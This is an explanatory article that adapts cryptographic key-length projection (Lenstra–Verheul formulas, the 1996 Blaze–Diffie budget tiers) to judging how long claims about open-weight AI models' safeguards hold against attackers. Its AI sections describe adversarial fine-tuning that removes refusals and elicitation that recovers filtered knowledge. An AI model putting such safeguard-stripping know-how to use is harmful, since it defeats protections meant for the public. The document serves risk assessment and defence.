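# Cryptographic key-length projections as a model for attacker budgets against open-weight AI models

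## Key lengths, open-weight models and attacker budgets

Key-length projection means choosing a cryptographic key's size by estimating what an attacker will be able to afford in the last year that a secret has to hold. A key that no computer can break in 2026 may be breakable in 2046, so a designer who considers only present attacks risks choosing too short a key. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) credits Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul with the first systematic attempt at such guidance, a 2000 paper that turned the estimate into a formula.

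Developers who publish AI models face a similar question. Anyone can save a copy of a published model and modify it for years, using cheaper computers and better techniques than existed at release. In both cases the answer depends on the attacker budget, meaning the money, computing power, time and skill the defender assumes an attacker has.

### Keys and security levels

A cipher scrambles data using a secret key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones). In a symmetric cipher, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. An attacker who has the scrambled file and knows which cipher produced it can try every key until one yields sensible text, a method called exhaustive search. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

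*Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks* (2010) defines a cipher's strength as the smallest budget with which an attacker can succeed. The cost of each step of the computation is subtracted from that budget. If testing one key costs C, testing all k-bit keys costs C × 2^k.

The cost of finding a key rises steeply with its length. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from 1977, has 56-bit keys, and Smart and Thomé report an estimate that finding one on Amazon's rented computers cost about $4,500 in 2018. The estimate for its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with 128-bit keys, was around 10^25 dollars, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 72 extra bits.

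*Key Lengths*, a 2004 handbook chapter by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra, defines a system as having a security level of λ bits if a successful attack takes effort of about 2^λ. The figure is approximate because one step may take more effort in one system than in another. For a good symmetric cipher, the security level equals the key length because no known attack is faster than exhaustive search.

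Key lengths for public-key systems are not comparable with those for symmetric ciphers. Each user of a public-key system has a public key, which anybody may use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The two keys are mathematically related, so an attacker can try to work out the private key from the public one instead of guessing it. Smart and Thomé write that an undergraduate could break a 128-bit key for RSA, the best-known public-key system, as a project, whereas breaking 128-bit AES is infeasible even with a quantum computer.

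Around 2000 the usual defaults, by their account, were 80 bits of security for symmetric ciphers, 160-bit keys for elliptic-curve systems and 1024-bit keys for RSA. These three numbers were meant to offer roughly the same protection, and the reason lies in the best known attack on each:

- **80-bit symmetric key.** The attacker searches up to 2^80 keys.
- **160-bit elliptic-curve key.** The public key contains a starting point on a curve and the result of adding that point to itself a secret number of times. There are about 2^160 possible secrets, but the best general methods need only about the square root of that number of steps, which is again 2^80.
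- **1024-bit RSA key.** The public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes, and whoever finds the primes has the private key. The fastest known method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes effort that grows roughly as exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)). For a 1024-bit n this comes to about 2^87, before corrections that the formula leaves out.

The RSA entry is the least reliable. Lenstra worked from the estimated cost of factoring hardware instead of the formula, and his tables give a 1024-bit RSA key a security level of 72 bits. That is weaker than 80 bits by a factor of 256, so "similar protection" is only a rough description. Extra key length also adds much less security in RSA than in a symmetric cipher. Lenstra estimated that a 2048-bit number costs at least two billion times as much to factor as a 1024-bit one, so the additional 1,024 bits of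 key add about 31 bits of security.

Designers need key-length projections mainly for public-key cryptography. Public-key operations slow down markedly as keys grow, so a designer has to estimate what key length will be enough and for how long. Designers hardly need projections for symmetric ciphers, because key length barely affects speed and they can choose 128 bits.

### Open weights and inability claims

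A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. The training data and code often stay private, but people can run or change the model without them.

The most common way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the existing weights at a fraction of the original training cost. Companies fine-tune models to serve a particular trade or language. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker uses the same technique to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, or to teach it more about a dangerous subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026)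 argues that enough adversarial fine-tuning, on enough data, will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can only make this more laborious.

Elicitation is a broader term that covers every way of getting a model to perform at its best, including better prompts, tools such as web search, more computing power at the time of use, and fine-tuning. It can defeat protections that look solid. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model whose developers had kept material on biological threats out of its training data. The model still answered questions on the subject well when testers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper.

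To justify a release, a developer may write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the argument can rely on filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts. The developer can't enforce these safeguards once the weights are published, because whoever runs the model can switch the filters off. The developer can still argue from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what attackers could already do by other means, or make an inability claim, which states that the model cannot do a specified dangerous thing even after an attacker has modified it.

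A claim that a model cannot do something is nearly meaningless without a stated attacker budget. For example, the claim that a model cannot guide a novice through producing a pathogen may be true for someone who only types questions into the released model, but false for someone with a few hundred dollars for fine-tuning. With an unlimited budget, the claim is false for every model, because the attacker could train a new, more capable one from scratch. An attacker with unlimited resources could likewise try every key of a cipher, so cryptographers state how much effort an attack requires, and claims about models need to include this too.

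Some AI safety practice already moves in this direction. Tse and colleagues propose judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before release, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this type that OpenAI ran on its gpt-oss models. But a test covers only the budget that the testers chose. Attackers choose their training budget after release, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out, so resistance to a fixed amount of fine-tuning is not durable protection.

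AI researchers also don't yet have an agreed unit for measuring attacks, as cryptographers have the bit. Casper and colleagues list training steps, tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), computing and human effort as rival measures. Adding a bit to a key doubles the attacker's costs while barely raising the defender's, and no known defence for open-weight models has that effect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an attacker who adapts can undo one class of defences, those that slow fine-tuning, for a linear increase in cost.

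### A file for 20 years, a model for five

Suppose a hospital encrypts a patient's file in October 2026 and must keep it secret until October 2046. Cryptographers can call these 20 years the protection lifetime. A thief copies the encrypted file and stores it. If the hospital later moves to a longer key, the stolen copy is still encrypted with the old one, so the key chosen in 2026 has to withstand the attacks of 2046. Lenstra assumes as a rule of thumb that the cost of a fixed attack halves every 18 months. At that rate, the attack becomes about 10,000 times cheaper over 20 years, which uses up a little over 13 bits of security.

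Suppose a developer publishes a model in October 2026, with an inability claim based on tests from that summer. Someone who downloads the weights then may still have them in October 2031, and the developer can neither recall nor repair them. Anyone who fine-tunes them in 2031 can use the computers of that year and any research published in the meantime. If readers take the claim to cover those five years, the 2026 tests must account for a budget that no attacker had in 2026.

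The analogy has limits even at this level. A decrypted file is either readable or not, whereas a model's dangerous abilities return gradually, and experts may disagree about when they amount to real help. The hospital could also choose its key length, but the developer has no equivalent setting, so a projection for a model is more useful for deciding whether, and for how long, to believe a claim.

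### What makes an attacker's reach grow

Three things change in the years between the defender's decision and the attack, and it helps to consider them separately because they change for different reasons.

Attacks get cheaper as the price of computing falls. Smart and Thomé report that the estimated cost of finding a DES key on Amazon's rented computers dropped from $14,700 in 2012 to $4,500 in 2018, purely because Amazon cut its prices. Cheaper computing helps attackers against every cipher, and it also helps anyone who fine-tunes a model.

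Attackers' budgets can also grow, either because the same attacker gets richer or because a richer one takes an interest. Academic code-breaking is a poor guide to the second possibility. Smart and Thomé recount that researchers in 1988 asked how large a number they could factor within a month using only free computing time. In 1994, more than 600 volunteers factored a 129-digit number, also using free computing time. The public record therefore shows what enthusiasts can do. Governments and criminal organisations are willing to pay, so what they could do remains guesswork.

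One attacker's spending on an open-weight model can also benefit others, whereas cracking the key to one file does not open anyone else's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish the result, and Tse and colleagues note that ordinary users can then download and run it without any of the team's skill. In effect, even attackers with little money can therefore benefit from the budget of the richest attacker willing to share.

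Finally, cryptanalytic progress produces attacks that need fewer steps on the same machine. In 1978 the inventors of RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing, but according to Smart and Thomé, numbers of that size remained unfactored for barely a decade. Progress is uneven. Lenstra found that better methods alone had halved the computation needed for factoring about every 18 months, a gain as fast as that from hardware, while decades of work on DES had produced no general attack better than exhaustive search. He also stressed that nothing regulates the pace, so the past trend may continue or someone may find a much better method.

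Better elicitation is the nearest counterpart for AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can raise a system's capabilities well beyond what its first safety evaluations showed. A fine-tuning recipe discovered in 2029 will work on weights from 2026 if it suits that type of model.

These gains multiply. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has $10,000 on release day. Some years later she has $20,000, computing costs a quarter as much, and new methods need a fifth as many steps. She can now do work that would have cost $400,000 on release day. This release-day equivalent budget is the one to compare with the original tests. The same fortyfold growth would offset a little more than five bits of a cipher's key length. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which Lenstra thought reasonable for hardware and factoring methods.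 The assumption is riskier for AI, where cheaper computing also lets people run more of the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Earlier forms of the comparison

The closest predecessor is an Effective Altruism Forum essay on safeguards against biological misuse, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. By its rule, a safeguard will hold for a given number of years only if breaking it today costs more than the attacker's budget multiplied by the factor by which costs are expected to fall over those years. According to the research group Epoch, whose figures the essay uses, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. Together, these cut the attacker's costs about 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold over three years. To hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years,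 a safeguard would therefore have to cost some $700,000 to break today. The essay estimates that the best existing safeguard, on a fairly small model, costs about $200 to break.

The essay's argument is key-length reasoning, although it never mentions cryptography. Its weak spot is the threefold figure. Epoch's rate describes training a model from scratch, and the cost of undoing a safeguard by fine-tuning may not fall at the same rate. The essay attaches heavy caveats to the figure. It also notes that a safeguard can't add more to an attacker's costs than the cost of training an equivalent model without it, which is falling too. Encryption has no such limit, because an attacker can't recreate the secret data independently.

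Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling likely attackers before a model is released. Both approaches resemble the attacker classes that cryptographers use, but neither includes a projection over time.

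A brief search found no one who has applied the whole cryptographic procedure to open-weight models, though it could easily have missed someone. The procedure starts from a known attack cost in a known year, applies separate growth rates for computing, money and methods, and sets a date on which the claim expires. The full comparison therefore appears to be this reference's own, and it has not had the decades of testing that the cryptographers' version has had.

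## The Lenstra–Verheul formula for projecting attacks

Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) is the full version of the paper that introduced key-length projection. Earlier advice on key lengths was scattered across research papers and product manuals, and readers often couldn't tell what assumptions it rested on. Lenstra and Verheul stated each assumption as a setting with a default value, then calculated the key lengths from those settings. They claimed that these lengths would be acceptable for commercial use over the next 20 to 30 years if existing trends held, but they did not claim to predict the future.

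The method takes an amount of computation that attackers could not reasonably afford in some past year and multiplies it by the growth in their means since then. A key is long enough for a given year if breaking it takes at least the amount of computation projected for that year.

### The four inputs

The life span is the protection lifetime. It enters the calculation as a final year, y, which the user has to choose.

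The security margin expresses how infeasible an attack must be. Lenstra and Verheul defined it as the year, s, until which the user was willing to trust DES, the 56-bit cipher of 1977. This year supplies a reference point because breaking DES takes a known amount of computation, and the user has named a date at which that amount seemed out of reach. Slides titled *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* add that users generally think they understand how much security they got from DES. Lenstra and Verheul rejected the alternative of requiring a key to be, for example, a million times harder to break than the hardest break on record, because the million is arbitrary, the public record may lag far behind what attackers can do, and some systems had no record at all.

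The computing environment covers how fast attackers' machines and budgets grow, and cryptanalysis covers how fast their methods improve. These two inputs need several settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| s | Year until which the user trusted DES | 1982 |
| m | Months in which computing power and memory double | 18 |
| t | 1 if m describes what a dollar buys, 0 if it describes all the computing attackers can get, whatever the price | 1 |
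| b | Years in which an attacker's budget doubles | 10 |
| r | Months in which better methods halve the work of breaking a given RSA key | 18 |
| c | The same for elliptic-curve keys, with 0 meaning no progress | 0 |

The value of m comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months. Lenstra and Verheul restated it as a doubling of the computing power and memory that a dollar buys, which could continue even if chips stopped improving. They tested the rate on DES. A 1980 estimate put the price of a machine that finds a DES key in two days at $50 million. At their rate, a $1 million machine would need about six hours by 1993. That year, the engineer Michael Wiener published a $1 million design with an expected time of 3.5 hours.

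The budget setting, b, follows the US gross national product, which grew from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $7,269 billion in 1995, roughly doubling every ten years. These figures are in current dollars, so b includes inflation. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that organisations that break keys get richer at the same pace as the economy. A user who worries about a much richer attacker has to choose a stricter margin.

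### From DES to any later year

The paper measures computation in Mips Years. One Mips Year is the work a DEC VAX 11/780, a computer introduced in 1977, can do in a year. By 2001 few people had a VAX to test on, so Lenstra and Verheul measured attacks running on a 450 MHz Pentium II, then a common PC processor, and counted a year of its work as 450 Mips Years.

An attacker who tries DES keys one after another will on average find the right one after half of the 2^56 possibilities. From the time a Pentium needs for one trial, the authors put the whole search at 5×10^5 Mips Years, or about 1,100 years on a single PC. They then projected what would be equally out of reach in year y:

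IMY(y) = 5×10^5 × 2^(12(y−s)/m) × 2^(t(y−s)/b)

IMY stands for "infeasible number of Mips Years". The first factor is the cost of breaking DES. In the second, 12(y−s) is the number of months since the reference year, and dividing by m gives the number of times computing power has doubled. The third factor does the same for budgets, which double every b years. If t is 0, the third factor equals 1, because m then already accounts for all the computing power attackers can get.

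With the defaults, attackers' computing power grows about 200-fold per decade. The amount of computation considered infeasible is therefore about 10^8 Mips Years in 1992, 2×10^10 in 2002 and 4×10^12 in 2012. Lenstra and Verheul note that these figures agree with the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's estimates, which were based on how much computing power might be available on the Internet.

The length of a symmetric key follows in one step. A 56-bit key costs 5×10^5 Mips Years and every further bit doubles the cost, so the key needs one extra bit for each doubling since year s. The number of doublings is the sum of the two exponents:

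key length = 56 + (y−s)(12/m + t/b)

The 5×10^5 cancels out, so an error in the estimated computing effort needed to break DES does not affect the recommended symmetric key lengths, though it does affect the public-key ones. The full formula also subtracts a small correction for ciphers slower than DES, because each trial takes the attacker longer.

For data that must stay secret until 2020, y−s is 38 years. Computing power doubles 38 × 12/18 = 25.3 times in that period, and budgets double 3.8 times. The key length is 56 + 25.3 + 3.8 = 85.1 bits, which rounds up to 86. The amount of computation projected to be infeasible in 2020 is 2.94×10^14 Mips Years, about 590 million times the 1982 figure. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 42 million and larger budgets for a factor of 14.

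The result depends far more on m than on b. If computing power doubled every 24 months instead of every 18, the formula would give 79 bits for 2020 instead of 86, and if it doubled every 12 months, the formula would give 98. If budgets doubled every five years instead of every ten, the formula would give 89.

### RSA keys

RSA needs a separate calculation, for which Lenstra and Verheul used the running-time formula of the number field sieve. Write L(n) for the value of that formula for a number n. On its own L(n) is unreliable. For a 512-bit number it comes to about 2×10^19 operations, whereas the researchers who factored such a number in August 1999 needed fewer than 3×10^17. The authors therefore used only the ratio between two values of L, starting from the 1999 factorisation, which took just under 10^4 Mips Years. A k-bit RSA key is long enough for year y if

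L(2^k) / L(2^512) ≥ IMY(y) × 2^(12(y−1999)/r) / 10^4

The left side is how many times harder the k-bit key is to break than the 512-bit one, and the right side is how many times harder it has to be. The right side includes the same growth in computing and budgets as before, and a new factor for cryptanalytic progress, which halves the work every r months. That factor starts from 1999 because the factorisation that year already used the best published methods.

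For 2020, 21 years of progress at the default rate amount to 14 halvings, or a factor of about 16,000. The key must therefore be about 4.8×10^14 times as hard to break as a 512-bit key, which requires at least 1881 bits.

Under the default settings, computing per dollar grows 1.59-fold a year and budgets grow 1.07-fold, so an attacker's capability against a symmetric cipher grows about 1.7-fold a year. Against RSA, better methods contribute another factor of 1.59, for a total of about 2.7. Over ten years, the attacker's capability grows about 200-fold against a fixed symmetric key and about 20,000-fold against a fixed RSA key. Around 2020, an RSA key has to grow by 56 bits a year to keep up, while a symmetric key has to grow by less than one.

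Lenstra and Verheul based r on the history of factoring since about 1970. They list fifteen developments, from entirely new algorithms to better ways of handling a single step, and saw no reason for such developments to stop. They also repeated the calculation starting from two earlier factorisations, of a 100-digit number in 1988 and a 129-digit number in 1994, and the recommended lengths hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the rate described the recent past, but whether it would continue was disputed. In *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths*, Silverman (2000) argued that one of the two main steps of the number field sieve, solving an enormous system of equations, was already close to its theoretical best, so further progress would need a method that shrank the system or avoided it. Silverman worked at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the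 company that sold RSA, but the objection is technical and deserves an answer on its merits. In the 2001 paper, Lenstra and Verheul answer it only with the historical trend.

### Elliptic-curve keys

For elliptic curves, Lenstra and Verheul started from a 109-bit key, which they estimated would take 2.2 million Mips Years to break. The number of steps in the best general attack doubles with every two bits of key, and each step gets slightly slower as the numbers grow. By default, the formula assumes that nobody finds a better attack, which gives a key length of 161 bits for 2020. If methods improve as fast as they did for RSA (c = 18), the length rises to 188 bits.

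Lenstra and Verheul published both figures and told readers to choose a value between them according to taste, since there was little evidence for a firmer recommendation. Since the basic attack appeared in 1978, researchers had made it about 1.4 times faster and found an efficient way to split it among many computers, but nothing else had threatened well-chosen curves. However, researchers regularly broke special types of curve, and some cryptographers thought the subject too young to trust. The 188-bit figure is also not a forecast in the way the RSA figure is, because it assumes smooth progress, while Lenstra and Verheul feared that any real advance against elliptic curves would be fatal. Choosing 188 bits protects a user against gradual improvement, which they considered less likely than a sudden collapse.

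For symmetric ciphers, Lenstra and Verheul avoid this difficulty by assuming no cryptanalytic progress, on the grounds that users would abandon a cipher once someone found a serious weakness in it.

### Lower bounds and unpublished attacks

Lenstra and Verheul meant their key lengths as lower bounds, so a key of the recommended size or longer should provide at least the chosen level of security. For this reason, they mostly underestimated the work an attacker has to do. For example, the figure of 2.2 million Mips Years for a 109-bit elliptic-curve key applies to systems built on prime numbers of a special form, which are faster to attack than systems built on primes in general. The RSA figures slightly overestimate the attacker's work, but Lenstra and Verheul left this uncorrected because the overestimate would disappear if users rounded the key lengths up.

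Overestimating attackers does little harm in cryptography, where it makes keys somewhat longer than necessary, but it may lead an AI developer to withhold a harmless open-weight model. Always erring on the side of caution therefore has a more serious drawback for model releases than for key lengths.

Lenstra and Verheul asked, "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" and assumed that secret work was many years ahead. They therefore rejected the argument that, because researchers had only just factored a 512-bit RSA modulus, 1024-bit RSA must be safe for a long time. They used the 512-bit factorisation to estimate how much computation an attack takes, and the DES reference point to estimate how much an attacker can afford.

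This separation is sensible but incomplete. If an intelligence agency in 1999 had a factoring method 100 times faster than the public one, the 10^4 Mips Years in the RSA calculation would be 100 times too high, and the security margin would have to compensate for the error. At the default RSA rate, this secret lead would bring every date in the table forward by a little under five years, if the secret method slows down with key length as the public one does.

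Attackers can also do only part of the work and hope to get lucky. Someone who searches a tenth of a cipher's keys has a 10% chance of finding the right one. The same fraction of the effort against an elliptic-curve key gives a 1% chance, and an unfinished run of the number field sieve gives none. DES users already faced the 10% kind of risk, so Lenstra and Verheul concluded that anyone who accepts DES as the standard for adequate security has already accepted at least as much risk from partial attacks as the other systems pose.

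### Changing the settings

Lenstra and Verheul explain how readers who don't share their defaults can replace them. Suppose a company trusted DES until 1995 and wants to protect data until 2005. Its reference year, s, is 13 years later than the default, so it can use the symmetric key length listed for 1992, which is 64 bits instead of 74. For RSA it can go back only about seven years, to 1998, which gives 879 bits instead of 1149. The RSA shift is smaller because changing s changes the assumed margin but doesn't undo cryptanalytic progress.

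*Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) still offers a web calculator that lets anyone do this. By changing the settings, two people who disagree about a recommended length can find out which assumption they disagree on and how much it changes the length, in bits.

### Equal computation and equal cost

Breaking the 86-bit cipher key for 2020 takes about as many Mips Years as breaking the 1881-bit RSA key for that year, so Lenstra and Verheul call the two computationally equivalent. Two systems are cost-equivalent if the hardware for breaking them in a fixed time costs the same. The two kinds of equivalence differ because some attacks run well on cheap special-purpose chips, while others need ordinary computers with a lot of memory.

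Lenstra and Verheul estimated that, at $100 for a stripped-down PC, enough PCs to perform a million Mips Years in one day would have cost $81 million in 1999. Special-purpose chips for searching DES keys could do the equivalent work for about $31,000, so an attacker who has to use PCs pays roughly 2,600 times as much for each Mips Year. They assumed that anyone attacking RSA would have to use PCs, because they thought special-purpose factoring machines were unlikely to matter. Under that assumption, a cost-equivalent RSA key for 2020 can be 1472 bits long instead of 1881.

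Lenstra and Verheul based their main recommendations on equal computation rather than equal cost. The cost comparison depends on the price of a PC, and advertised prices at the time ranged from $450 down to nothing for machines that came with conditions. An attacker who borrows idle computers over the Internet also pays nothing, and the two measures then no longer differ. Lenstra and Verheul wanted results that didn't depend on such judgments, and warned readers to take the factor of 2,600 "with a large grain of salt".

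Silverman thought this was backwards, because it treats processor time as the attacker's only expense. The number field sieve also needs memory, which grows with the square root of the running time. The 1999 factorisation used machines with 64 megabytes each. He estimated that a 1024-bit number would need about 170 gigabytes per machine. At 50 cents per megabyte, his price, that comes to $85,000 of memory for each $100 processor. Lenstra and Verheul answered that memory gets cheaper as fast as processors do, while the need for it grows only with the square root of the work, so future computers would have more than enough. Silverman doubted that ordinary buyers would ever want machines with so much memory, and without a mass market the price might not fall.

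The three approaches give very different estimates of the strength of a 1024-bit RSA key. Around 2000, it was equivalent to a 74-bit cipher key by equal computation, an 85-bit key by Lenstra and Verheul's version of equal cost, and a key of about 96 bits by Silverman's. The 22-bit gap corresponds to a factor of about four million in the attacker's work, and none of it comes from disagreement about the future. Cost estimates for attacks on AI models could differ just as widely, because they have no agreed unit.

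### Lenstra's simpler version

Lenstra revised the method in his 2004 handbook chapter. Giry and Bulens describe the revised version as easier to understand because the user has fewer settings to manage. It measures the cost of an attack in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it runs. The $50 million machine of 1980 needed two days to break DES, so the attack cost 100 million dollar-days. The cost halves every 18 months in this method, so it had dropped to about 40 million dollar-days by 1982.

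Lenstra made this figure the definition of adequate protection. A system is adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year still costs about 40 million dollar-days. For symmetric ciphers the required security level is

λ(y) = 56 + 2(y−1982)/3

The fraction is the number of 18-month periods since 1982. For 2020 the formula gives 81.3, or 82 bits rounded up, compared with 86 in the 2001 paper. The difference comes from the budget setting, which Lenstra dropped. In the older model, the price of a one-day attack on an adequate key rises from $40 million in 1982 to $555 million in 2020, because attackers have more to spend. In the newer one it stays at $40 million, which inflation alone makes a smaller sum every year, so the simpler formula sets a slowly weakening standard. Under the newer formula, an 80-bit key is adequate until 2018, about five years longer than in the 2001 table.

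The RSA rule has the same structure as before but works in money:

L(2^b) / L(2^1024) × 400 ≥ 40 × 2^(4(y−2004)/3)

Here b is the length of the RSA key in bits. The number 400 is the estimated cost, in millions of dollar-days, of factoring a 1024-bit number in 2004, and 40 is the threshold for adequate protection. The last factor doubles every nine months, because cheaper hardware and better methods each halve the cost of factoring every 18 months. Lenstra calls this the "double Moore factoring law". The estimated cost of factoring a 1024-bit key starts at ten times the threshold and falls to it after two and a half years, in 2006.

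The figure of 400 million comes from a design study for a then-unbuilt factoring machine that would cost at most $1 million and finish within a year. Special-purpose hardware thus became the reference point only three years after Lenstra and Verheul had judged it unlikely to have a noticeable effect on RSA. This reversal shows how quickly an informed assumption about attackers can go out of date.

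Lenstra was also unsure how steeply the cost of factoring rises with key length, because this depends on how the attacker carries out the most laborious stage. He gave a cautious answer and an optimistic one. The table compares them with the 2001 figures, with all lengths in bits:

| Protection until | Cipher, 2001 | Cipher, 2004 | RSA 2001, equal computation | RSA 2001, equal cost | RSA 2004, optimistic to cautious |
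|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 78 | 75 | 1369 | 1056 | 1112–1153 |
| 2020 | 86 | 82 | 1881 | 1472 | 1387–1569 |
| 2030 | 93 | 88 | 2493 | 2016 | 1698–2064 |
| 2040 | 101 | 95 | 3214 | 2656 | 2048–2645 |

Lenstra's 2004 range for RSA is close to the older equal-cost figures and far below the equal-computation ones. He measured everything in dollar-days, and so in effect adopted the notion of equivalence that he and Verheul had earlier set aside as too subjective.

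### Was 1982 a sound reference point?

All these numbers depend on the claim that DES was safe enough in 1982, and the evidence for it is weak. The US government planned to review DES every five years, starting in 1982, and Lenstra and Verheul inferred that it was good enough for commercial use at least until then. Lenstra later added that so many organisations had adopted DES that there must have been a broad consensus in its favour. But organisations adopt government standards for many reasons, and experts disagreed about DES. Smart and Thomé recount that when DES was new, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine would make it insecure against a determined attacker.

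Silverman made the opposite objection to the date, arguing that treating DES as vulnerable in 1982 made the whole projection too pessimistic because nobody had publicly broken it until 1997. He found it "baffling" that 1024-bit RSA keys should be safe only until 2002. Lenstra and Verheul replied that he had misread them. The year s is when a user stops relying on DES, and a responsible user stops well before she expects anyone to break it. Their table meant that until 2002 a 1024-bit key would be as hard to break, relative to attackers' means, as DES had been in 1982, not that the key would be broken in 2003. The largest RSA number that researchers had publicly factored by 2021 had 829 bits, according to Smart and Thomé.

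The reply corrects the misreading, but it doesn't explain why the margin should be this size. By the formula's own rates, attackers' means grew about 2,900-fold between 1982 and 1997, so a user who accepts the default demands 2,900 times as much protection as one who would have trusted DES until the year of its public defeat. The margin looks less generous in money. Taken literally, 40 million dollar-days also describes a machine that costs $110,000, not counting the design work, and finds one key after running for a year. In 1982, a company with a single very valuable secret could hardly have assumed that no attacker could afford one.

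Lenstra and Verheul conceded that needing $50 million and two days to break DES was not an insurmountable obstacle for certain organisations even in 1980, and that their default covers commercial applications, not well-funded government agencies. They also repeated a story that Wiener, after presenting his DES-breaking design at a conference, was offered a similar five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. The 1982 reference point fails as a claim about what no attacker could do, but it holds up better as a statement of the risk that ordinary businesses had accepted, knowingly or not.

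By Lenstra's conversion, a user who wants a hundred times more protection moves the reference year back ten years, to 1972, when DES did not yet exist. The arithmetic still works, but the year no longer corresponds to anyone's experience with DES, and that experience was the main argument for using DES as the yardstick.

An error in the reference point has a limited effect because key length depends on the logarithm of the attacker's effort. If the reference point is wrong by a factor of 100, a symmetric key changes by less than seven bits. Someone who trusts DES until 1997 instead of 1982 gets 74 bits for 2020 instead of 86, and a 128-bit key is long enough either way. The choice matters more for RSA, where it reduces the key from 1881 bits to about 1460, but a 2048-bit key is still long enough for both. The developer of an open-weight model can't compensate for a wrong starting figure with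 a longer key, so that figure needs better support than a review date.

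## Attackers sorted by budget in the 1996 study and the ECRYPT reports

Cryptographers can also base key length on attackers' budgets, which doesn't require deciding how long DES deserved trust. They list the likely attackers, estimate what each can spend and how quickly each could find a key with that money, and choose a key long enough to resist the richest attacker they are worried about.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) sorted attackers by budget in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, written when US export rules generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, hired the seven authors to estimate adequate key lengths. Software companies stood to gain from a finding that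 40 bits were too few, but the paper lists the price and speed of each machine, so readers can redo the calculations.

### Five attackers and their equipment

An ordinary PC is an expensive way to search for keys because much of its price goes toward parts the search doesn't need. In 1995, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can reconfigure for a particular task, cost $200 and tested 30 million DES keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a PC that cost ten times as much. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for only one task, cost $10 and tested 200 million keys a second, but only well-funded attackers could afford to design one.

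| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key | Bits needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Almost nothing | Spare time on PCs | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA or ASIC | 24 or 0.18 seconds | 19 days or 3 hours | 60 |
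| Big company | $10 million | FPGA or ASIC | 0.7 or 0.005 seconds | 13 hours or 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

With the same type of chip, doubling the budget halves the time needed to find a key. But a bigger budget can also buy a better type of chip, so the big company, with 1,000 times as much money as the small business, finds a DES key about 130,000 times as fast.

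The last column applies different standards to different attackers. ECRYPT II's *ECRYPT2 Yearly Report on Algorithms and Keysizes (2011-2012)* (2012) calculates that these key lengths would hold off the first four attackers for seven to nine months, but the big company and the agency for only about ten weeks. Blaze and colleagues based the agency's key length on price instead of time. If the agency ran its $300 million machine continuously for three years, it would find only five 75-bit keys a year, at $19 million each, so few secrets would be worth the expense.

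The 60 bits for the corporate department are harder to defend, because they give months of protection only if the department buys FPGAs. With the ASICs that the same row allows, it would find a 60-bit key in about two days.

### One length for everybody, plus 20 years

Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for everyone, rather than 55 bits for people who feared only small businesses. Strong encryption cost hardly more than weak encryption, so they saw little reason to match the key length to the value of the data. Their recommendation therefore depends only on the intelligence agency's budget.

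They wanted data to stay secure for 20 years, to cover both the working life of the equipment and how long the secrets matter. Under Moore's law, computing power per dollar doubles 13.3 times in that period, which they rounded up to 14 extra bits. This brought the total to 89 bits, and they recommended 90. The calculation assumes that computers get cheaper but the agency's budget stays at $300 million.

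Lenstra and Verheul's formula also lets budgets grow, yet its default for 2015 is 82 bits, eight fewer than the figure from Blaze and colleagues. Eight bits is a factor of 256 in the attacker's work. The figures differ because Blaze and colleagues started from what a rich agency could do in 1995, while Lenstra and Verheul started from a risk that ordinary businesses had accepted in 1982.

DES also fares worse by the 1996 study's standard. Subtracting 14 bits from 75 gives 61 bits for 1975, so DES, with its 56-bit key, was already five bits too short when its designers proposed it.

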